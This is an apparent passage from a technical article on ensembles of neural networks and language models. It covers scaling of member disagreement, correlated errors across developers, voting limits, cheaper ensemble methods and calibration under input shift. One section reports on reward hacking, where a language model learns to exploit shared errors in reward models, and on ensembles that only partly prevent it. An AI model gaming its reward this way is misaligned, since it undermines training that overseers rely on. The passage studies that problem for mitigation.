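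The test text was 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are public model families with several training runs at each size. DataDecide has two series, one trained on the text collection C4 and the other on Dolma. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations, so their members differ in more than their random seed. The researchers trained the character-level models themselves.

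| Family | Members per ensemble | Parameters per member | Spread exponent $\gamma$ | Unseen exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8–10 | 70 million–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 3 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 3 | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 2 | 0.5 billion–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
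| Character-level | 2–3 | 0.9 million–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 |

The Pythia exponent depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. The value of 0.200 comes from only three sizes. Adding two smaller sizes, down to 14 million parameters, gives 0.138, the paper's main estimate for the family. Also including runs that the researchers had excluded for unusually high loss gives 0.169. Three or five sizes are too few to estimate a slope precisely, but all three values are below the exponent for the unseen loss.

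In every family, the unseen loss falls faster than the spread, so the recoverable share grows. Suppose an ensemble of DataDecide models trained on C4 recovers 10% of the reducible loss and leaves 90% unseen. With members ten times larger, the spread falls to 69% of its former value and the unseen loss to 57%. The recoverable share is now

$$\frac{0.69\times10}{0.69\times10+0.57\times90}\approx12\%$$

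The members disagree less than before, yet their disagreement accounts for more of the remaining error.

The spread may fall slowly partly because it persists on difficult tokens. When the researchers grouped tokens by how uncertain a separate model was about them, disagreement among the Pythia models fell quickly with size on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones. The researchers do not know why the overall result follows a power law.

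### How much depends on the irreducible loss

Nobody can measure $E$ directly, because the true distribution of text is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting it to the losses of 28 ensembles from the five public series. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.352. They lowered the upper end to 0.334 because a large public model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had already reached that loss.

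The spread doesn't depend on $E$, but the recoverable share does. Applying different values to the smallest and largest Delphi ensembles gives the following shares:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Recoverable share, 447 million parameters | Recoverable share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share grows throughout the plausible range, but the increase could be anywhere from about 1 to about 5 points. It would shrink only if the irreducible loss were below a threshold between 0.144 and 0.204, depending on the family.

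The fitted curves give a share of 17% to 33% for public families with a trillion parameters per member, or 10% to 42% when $E$ varies across its range, so more than half of the reducible loss would still be unseen. These ranges are too narrow because they omit uncertainty about the spread fits, the training runs and the choice of text. The fits also assume that the unseen loss follows a power law. A power law for the total reducible loss fits the current data about equally well, but would eventually imply a share above 100%, which is impossible.

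The researchers also checked the trend without choosing a value for $E$, by using a stronger model's predictions in place of the true distribution. The recoverable share again grew overall with size. For the largest models in each public family, disagreement predicted the distance from the stronger model better than a single member's entropy did. In the Qwen family, for example, disagreement explained 54% of the variation between contexts, compared with 10% for entropy. Entropy did better for the character-level models at every size. This check cannot count errors that the stronger model also makes.

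A larger recoverable share does not always improve an ensemble. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for disagreeing with another that had shared most of its training. The spread became 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the members became worse. This cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain, so the ensemble's loss hardly changed. Abe and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in large image classifiers.

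### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Combining models from several companies might seem a better way to avoid shared errors than changing the random seed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models really are, using three datasets:

- Answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, published on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
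- Answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University.
- Scores that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job description. People had scored 450 of these pairs by hand.

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. To exclude that effect, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

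Some of the errors that models shared were hard to explain. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

A regression then related each pair's agreement to the models' characteristics. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for developer and architecture where these were known. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The résumé scores showed the same pattern when a model's error was measured as the difference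 between its score and the human score.

Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions, but their errors could also overlap because the questions they still miss have a particularly tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract better models. An error in the answer key would also increase the measured overlap, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. The study shows that errors overlap, but it doesn't measure how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

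Shared errors also affect tests in which one language model grades another. If the grader would make the same error, it marks the wrong answer as correct. In the study, graders consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### Majority voting on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows how shared errors affect a vote. Fifteen models without internet access answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models ranged from Command R, a 2024 model, to newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

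| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 60% on HELM describes pairs of models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the 87% measures the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question missed by only one model would count as 100%, and the figure would be high even if the models shared no misconceptions.

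If 15 models with an average accuracy of 74.6% erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, roughly 14 points lower, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

Majority voting was almost 10 points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because it counted the weakest models' votes equally. Voting is a poor choice if the best model is already known, but otherwise it is much safer than picking a model at random.

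They also argue that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer $1-0.75^{15}=98.7\%$ of the time, so the 98.4% is not evidence of collective knowledge. On 43 of the 48 questions that the vote got wrong, at least one model had chosen the right option, but nothing in the votes showed which model was right.

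The ten hardest questions show some sources of shared error. One concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Two depended on a document that the models did not receive. On another two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and every model chose something else. One question had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Defects in the test therefore explain some of the apparent agreement on wrong answers.

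### The floor that correlation sets for voting

Adding more voters does not solve the problem if their errors are correlated. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the limit for yes/no questions on which every model has the same accuracy $a$, above one half, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. They give each model $j$ a hidden score on each question:

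$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

Here $U$ describes how easy the question is for all the models, and $\xi_j$ is specific to model $j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model $j$ answers wrongly if $Z_j$ is below a threshold $\tau=\Phi^{-1}(1-a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This threshold makes each model right with probability $a$.

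With infinitely many voters, the individual terms $\xi_j$ average out, and the majority is wrong exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U<\tau$. The error rate of the vote is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Turkmen and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, no other way of combining the answers has a lower error rate. The table applies the formula to models that are each right 80% of the time.

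| Correlation $\rho$ | Error of one model | Error of infinitely many models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 12.8% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 18.8% |

This floor for votes corresponds to the variance that remains after averaging correlated predictions. The correlation here is between the hidden scores, not the errors.

The last two correlations in the table are realistic. On medical exam questions converted to yes/no form, 12 language models had an average correlation of 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

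Errors are less correlated between model families than within them, so an ensemble may benefit from drawing its voters from several families. Turkmen and colleagues built ensembles by repeatedly adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical questions, their best ensemble had five models from four developers and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% when the most accurate models were chosen without regard to correlation. A method that mainly avoided redundancy added much weaker models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

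Voting helped only slightly in either case, since the best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one test run. Performance also worsened with all 12 models in the ensemble, but the floor does not explain that. The method for combining answers had to learn what each pattern of votes meant, and it had only about 6,700 examples for the 4,096 patterns that 12 models can produce.

The formula's limit applies only to one idealised group of models. Adding a model with unusually independent errors could bring a real ensemble's error below that limit, and so could using evidence from outside the models, such as the text of the relevant law.

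### Reward-model ensembles

Shared errors do more harm when a system searches for them. This can happen when developers train a language model with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

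An ensemble of reward models can help avoid rewarding flawed answers if training uses the lowest of their scores or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give a flawed answer scores of 9, 8 and 2, and a good answer 6, 6 and 6. The flawed answer has the higher average, 6.3 to 6, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 6 to 2. If all three models overrate long answers, however, a padded answer might score 7, 7 and 7. It would beat the good answer on both average and minimum, and a disagreement penalty would not change the result because the three scores are identical.

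*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a larger reward model as the standard of truth. Scoring answers cautiously with an ensemble almost eliminated overoptimisation when the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning, cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. However, the experiment could not detect errors that the larger model shared with the ensemble, because a bad answer that both wrongly scored highly would have counted as good.

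In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the final fine-tuning differed. With both kinds, the language models still learned to exploit errors that all the reward models in the ensemble made.

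## One larger model or a cheaper ensemble instead

Training five networks takes about as much computation as training one network with five times as many parameters. A fair comparison is therefore between the ensemble and that larger network, which may also avoid some of the errors that all the ensemble's members share. The larger network has usually matched or beaten the ensemble when training data are plentiful, but ensembles of language models have done better when data are scarce. Other kinds of ensemble need less computation, but in most of them the members disagree less, which makes averaging less useful.

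### What equal cost means

Suppose an ensemble has four language models, each with 1 billion parameters and each trained on the same 20 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the compute for a prediction is roughly proportional to parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe two kinds of single model that cost as much to train as such an ensemble:

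| | Parameters | Training tokens | Relative training compute | Relative compute per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 4 × 1 billion | 20 billion | 4 | 4 |
| One model, same data | 4 billion | 20 billion | 4 | 4 |
| One model, more data | 2 billion | 40 billion | 4 | 2 |

The last row follows the Chinchilla law, a 2022 finding that the best way to use a larger training budget for a language model is to increase parameters and data together. The model in that row also takes less compute to run than the ensemble, but it is an option only if another 20 billion tokens exist.

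Researchers can also compare an ensemble with a single network of equal accuracy, regardless of how much compute each uses. This tests whether the ensemble offers anything the single network lacks.

### Four networks against one wider network

In 2022, Abe and colleagues averaged four 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with one 18-layer network whose layers were four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure.

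For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one ordinary 18-layer network. The two improvements were correlated at 0.81 on the test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the wide network mostly helped with the same images.

Part of this correlation would arise with any two better models, because both improvements are measured against the same small network and are largest where that network was badly wrong. In the more informative control comparisons, the improvements from the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as those from two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. An ensemble of 11-layer networks of an older design gave much the same result.

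However, the wide network had about four times as many parameters as the whole ensemble. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its inputs times its outputs, so a network four times as wide as one ensemble member has about 16 times as many parameters. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network that does as well is not always easy. They found only practical reasons like this to prefer the ensemble.

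### When an infinite ensemble equals one infinite model

Dern and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the similarity. Their random-feature regressors have the form

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta_i$ and leaves the random $\omega_i$ fixed. With more features than training points ($D>N$), many choices of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. As $D$ grows, the prediction approaches

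$$h_\infty(x)=k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the training answers, and $k_N(x)$ and $K$ contain the same kernel values as in the Gaussian process formula. According to their theorem, an infinite ensemble of finite regressors also equals $h_\infty(x)$, so adding features and adding members would lead to the same function.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- All the regressors train on the same data and differ only in their random features, which are independent draws from one distribution.
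- Each regressor has more features than there are training points and fits them exactly, with no penalty on large weights.
- After the transformation that removes correlations, extreme feature values are rare.
- No training input's feature values are a linear combination of those at the other training inputs. The common feature $\max(0,\omega^\top x)$ can violate this condition, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to it satisfy it.

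These conditions do not quite guarantee exact equality. A small example has one training input, with the answer 1, and one test input. Each random feature is equally likely to have the values 1 and 2 at the training and test inputs, respectively, or the values 2 and −1. A regressor's prediction at the test input is the sum of the products of the two values, divided by the sum of the squared training values. With infinitely many features, the products cancel and the prediction is 0. With two features, the prediction is 2 if both are of the first type, −0.5 if both are of the second, and 0 if they differ. An infinite ensemble of two-feature regressors therefore predicts $\frac{1}{4}\times2-\frac{1}{4}\times0.5=0.375$.

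The gap shrinks to about 0.002 with 200 features, so the theorem is still a good approximation for large regressors. The gap is zero if the transformed feature values are independent and average zero. In a test with 200 features and 6 training points, Dern and colleagues saw no difference between the infinite model and an average of 10,000 regressors.

With a limited budget, an ensemble and a single larger model should also have similar errors. Averaging four regressors with 200 random features each divides the variance caused by the random features by four. A single regressor with 800 features has about the same variance as that average, because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features.

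A small penalty on large weights changes little, since the difference between the two infinite models grows at most in proportion to the penalty. A strong penalty could make them differ more. Deep networks also learn their features, and multi-view theory gives a reason why independent networks would learn different ones. But Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of small three-layer networks predicted California house prices about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. This is useful evidence that the two perform alike, though it comes from one easy dataset.

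### Ensembles when training data run out

The strongest evidence for ensembles over larger models comes from language models trained on limited data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* notes that the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. The researchers limited the training data to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

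With the usual settings, larger models soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted the small dataset. Larger models became better again once the researchers used much stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard value. The loss then followed

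$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The constant, 3.43, is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. The researchers fitted similar curves to ensembles, with the number of members in place of $N$.

| What increases without limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best model with the usual weight decay) | 3.75 |
| Parameters of one model, with tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
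| Members of 300 million parameters, tuned as single models | 3.34 |
| Members of 300 million parameters, tuned for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of members and their size | 3.17 |

The networks that worked best in a large ensemble were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the network that worked best alone. Each one overfits more, but averaging reduces the variance that overfitting adds. Tuning one network and copying its settings to every member can therefore miss part of the gain from ensembling.

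The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes and small ensembles, but the measured results support the same conclusion. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model. Eight of these models, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, reached 3.32, compared with about 3.45 predicted by the fitted curve for a single model of that size. The comparison does not hold training compute equal, because single models did best with 16 passes through the data at 300 million parameters and 8 passes at the two larger sizes. Members can also be too small, since even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter models had a higher estimated loss than an infinitely large single model.

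These results do not contradict the random-feature theorem, because the language models learn their own features and their strong weight decay violates the theorem's assumption of little or no penalty.

Ensembling also helped when the researchers continued training an existing model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One such model averaged 35.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. Training one model on the full 73 billion tokens, with the settings from earlier work, gave 39.2%.

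Distillation can remove the extra computation needed to run eight models. The researchers generated text with the eight-member ensemble and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) provides further support for ensembling, from training on 100 million tokens. With earlier recipes, spending more compute could increase the loss. The paper's recipe adjusts settings such as weight decay to the size of the model, and divides compute between making members larger and adding more of them. It lowered the loss by more than 0.15 nats, and the loss kept falling as compute grew. Some of that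 gain comes from the better settings, so it does not measure the benefit of ensembling alone.

### Fixed budgets when data are plentiful

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with larger models in a more ordinary setting, where extra parameters still reduce the loss. An ensemble of $S$ models with $N$ parameters each improves on its average member by the spread. A single model with $SN$ parameters, trained on the same data, improves on that member because it is larger. The ensemble has the lower loss if

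$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)cN^{-\gamma}>\left(1-S^{-\alpha}\right)aN^{-\alpha}$$

The left side is the spread and the right side is the gain from greater size, where $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Here $\alpha$ describes how fast a single model's loss falls with its size. In the fits, $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, so the right side shrinks faster as the models grow.

Suppose that $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.15$, and that at the current size, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 0.040, while averaging a pair of models lowers it by 0.020. If all the models were 100 times larger, both gains would be about 0.010, and beyond that size averaging would lower the loss more. The same reasoning applies when the single model also gets more data, but the crossover comes at a larger size.

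At the sizes tested, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, whether the two were matched on data and parameters or only on training compute. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialised text, such as chess games, sheet music in text form and computer-checked proofs, the ensemble members disagreed more, and some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model.

The predicted crossover on ordinary text depends on both power laws holding well beyond the measured models, so the current results favour a larger model when fresh data are available. This is compatible with the findings of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which favoured ensembles because its models reused a small dataset many times.

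### What cheaper ensembles save

Several methods produce varied predictions for less than the cost of a full ensemble. They save different things:

| Method, with $M$ members | Training | Weights to store | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ full runs | $M$ networks | $M$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One network | $M$ |
| BatchEnsemble | One joint run | Slightly more than one network | $M$, in one batch |
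| LoRA ensemble | One full run and $M$ short ones | One network and $M$ small adapters | $M$ |
| Late branching | One shared start and $M$ endings | $M$ networks | $M$ |
| Cross-validation folds | $M$ runs on part of the data | $M$ networks | $M$ |

None of these methods reduces the number of passes, so a system that needs low computing costs at prediction time gains more from distillation.

Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one network with dropout switched on, is the simplest to add to an existing network.

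BatchEnsemble gives every member the same weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and adjusts it with two short vectors that belong to that member:

$$W_m=W\circ(r_m s_m^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so member $m$ rescales the layer's inputs by $s_m$ and its outputs by $r_m$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks store 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble stores 1 million shared weights and 8,000 member-specific numbers.

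### Two opposite results for BatchEnsemble

Two studies from January 2026 disagree about whether these small adjustments make the members different enough. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and measured disagreement using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The last column shows how well each method separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

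| | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 3.4% | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.1% | 0.022 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 3.2% | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.7% | 0.037 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble was barely distinguishable from a single network. Dropout improved the probabilities but not the accuracy. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and predictions.

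Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separate networks. The proof is weak evidence by itself, because a restricted set of weights can still produce quite different functions. The measured lack of disagreement between members is much stronger evidence.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that BatchEnsemble generally matched deep ensembles and did better than Monte Carlo dropout on five tabular datasets and two time series. It had the best accuracy and log loss on a census income dataset, and the most accurate forecasts on both time series. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 32 units, and each ensemble had ten members.

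Matching a deep ensemble is weak evidence for a method when the deep ensemble is no better than a single network. On a dataset of speech sounds, for example, all four methods, including a single network, had about the same accuracy, log loss, Brier score and ECE. The census and time-series results are better evidence for BatchEnsemble.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble members struggle to differ because convolutional networks reuse weights across an image. They acknowledge that this cannot explain the handwritten-digit test, which used a network without convolutions. The scale of training may also matter, since Zamyatin and colleagues note that the original 2020 experiments, which were more favourable, used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes instead of 75. Until someone tests these explanations, measuring how much the members disagree is a quick way to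 check whether BatchEnsemble is working on a given task.

### Members that share most of their training

Another way to save compute is to copy a partly trained network and finish each copy with a different data order, as Lion and colleagues did with image classifiers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this costs, using their character-level language models. If the copies separate after a fraction $b/T$ of the training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, is about

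$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

For an ensemble of five, the formula gives the following trade-off:

| Shared part of training | Training compute saved | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 63% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest branch in the experiment came after 62.5% of the training. Even a short shared start considerably reduces disagreement between the members, which is consistent with Lion and colleagues' finding that averaging helps less within one basin.

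The same problem affects ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction $BA$ for a weight matrix $W$, so the adapted layer uses $W+BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the correction has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ contain 16,000 numbers in total. An ensemble can use many adapters with a single copy of the model.

In the character-level models, pairs of LoRA adapters had a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs of fully trained copies that branched from the same point. Even when the rank was raised to half the model's width, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues found more favourable results for LoRA ensembles in classification, but that comparison was with other fine-tuned models that shared a pretrained network. LoRA may therefore capture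 much of the variation that fine-tuning introduces but miss what separate pretraining runs would add.

### Cross-validation folds

In some fields, an ensemble is a by-product of testing. Five-fold cross-validation, for example, divides the data into five parts, called folds, and trains five networks, each with a different fold held out to measure accuracy. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, does this by default and then averages the five networks' predictions.

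Many researchers combine the models from cross-validation and call the result a deep ensemble, although its members were trained on different data. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in medical images. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation folds.

Kirscher and colleagues then compared five folds with five random seeds on three datasets in which several experts had outlined the same images. Accuracy was almost equal. The table gives three other measures: average calibration error, which is related to ECE; the average error when the ensemble withholds its most uncertain cases; and the correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the experts' disagreement.

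| | MRI scans | CT scans | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, folds | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| Calibration error, seeds | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Error when abstaining, folds | 0.097 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Error when abstaining, seeds | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Correlation with experts' disagreement, folds | 0.544 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Correlation with experts' disagreement, seeds | 0.545 | 0.492 | 0.729 |

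Seeds were better calibrated on every dataset. They were also slightly better at flagging failures, but the paper does not mark those differences as statistically significant. Folds followed the experts' disagreement more closely on two of the three datasets, by about 0.01. Kirscher and colleagues recommend seeds for deciding which cases to refer to a doctor, and folds as a rough indicator of where experts would disagree.

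The calibration result is a convincing practical reason to prefer seeds over folds, but its cause is unclear. Each seed-based network trained on all the available data, while each fold-based network trained on 80%, so the seeds may have done better simply because they saw more examples. Training five seeds on the same 80% would test this. A team that has already run cross-validation may still prefer folds, because it already has that ensemble and would need five more training runs for the seed-based one.

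## Changed inputs: accuracy and calibration under covariate shift

When inputs change, a deep ensemble usually stays more accurate and better calibrated than its members, but both accuracy and calibration still get worse. Its results on ordinary test data predict most of its advantage in accuracy, so a single network that does equally well on ordinary data tends to be about as accurate on changed inputs.

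### What covariate shift changes

The joint distribution of inputs and answers has two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation between input and answer, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays from one scanner and then buys a different scanner. The new images look different, but the same signs still indicate the same diseases. A change in $P(y\mid x)$ is concept drift, which needs different remedies.

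A network that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ exactly for every input would be immune to covariate shift. Real networks learn it only approximately, and mainly for inputs like those in the training set.

Calibration can fail even if the model's prediction for each input stays the same, because calibration is an average over inputs. Suppose a classifier is always 80% confident, and is right on 90% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. If half the photographs come from each group, its accuracy is 80% and it is perfectly calibrated. If night-time photographs rise to 80% of the total, its accuracy falls to $0.8\times70+0.2\times90=74\%$, so it is overconfident by six percentage points.

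Many experiments create a shift by blurring images or adding noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is covariate shift only to the extent that the answer can still be recovered from the image. If thick cloud covers a whole satellite image, even the best possible model can only guess what lies below and should lower its confidence.

### Accuracy, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

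A model can lose accuracy but stay calibrated. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on blurred images and its confidence falls by the same amount, users still know how far to trust it. In most of the tests below, confidence falls too little.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs is a separate task. If an animal classifier receives a picture of a teapot, none of its classes is correct, so accuracy and calibration are not very informative. At most, the classifier can give a warning, such as low confidence or high entropy. Good calibration does not guarantee useful warnings, because a calibrated model can give every input the same confidence, including the teapot. New classes also go beyond covariate shift in the strict sense, because the set of possible labels has changed.

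### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tested:

- a single network without any correction
- the same kind of network with temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary held-out data
- Monte Carlo dropout
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of one value and averages predictions over random draws
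- dropout or variational inference applied only to the last layer
- a deep ensemble of ten networks

The image experiments used 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet. Each test set had 80 corrupted versions, made by applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew stronger. The ensemble was the most accurate method under shift. On mild corruptions several methods had similarly low calibration errors, but on strong ones the ensemble had the lowest.

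The benchmark's appendix pools the five intensity levels and gives quartiles. An upper quartile of 11.0%, for example, means ECE was above 11.0% on a quarter of the corrupted test sets.

| ECE on corrupted images | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
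| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest in the upper quartiles, where calibration is worst. In the lower quartiles, dropout did slightly better on both datasets. But dropout had a worse median Brier score on ImageNet than an uncorrected single network (0.754 against 0.733), even though its ECE was less than half the single network's. The ensemble had the best median Brier score on both datasets (0.299 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on ImageNet).

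Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but five networks already gave most of the gain.

### Why a fixed temperature fails

If a shift cuts accuracy from 90% to 60%, the predictions need a higher temperature, but temperature scaling keeps the one fitted on ordinary data. An ensemble can respond to some extent, because its members tend to disagree more on shifted images, which lowers the confidence of their average. (As Abe and colleagues found, this rise in disagreement mostly follows the members' own uncertainty.)

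When the corruption is severe, disagreement between ensemble members rises much too little to keep the ensemble calibrated. In their study of BatchEnsemble, Zamyatin and colleagues also tested ordinary deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption level. Disagreement rose nearly fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.176, but the ensemble's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206.

| CIFAR-10, highest corruption level | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
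|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 32.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 25.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 20.6% |

If all of the ensemble's calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78% while its accuracy was 57.5%. It was far better calibrated than the single network, but its probabilities were still unreliable.

### Where other methods did better

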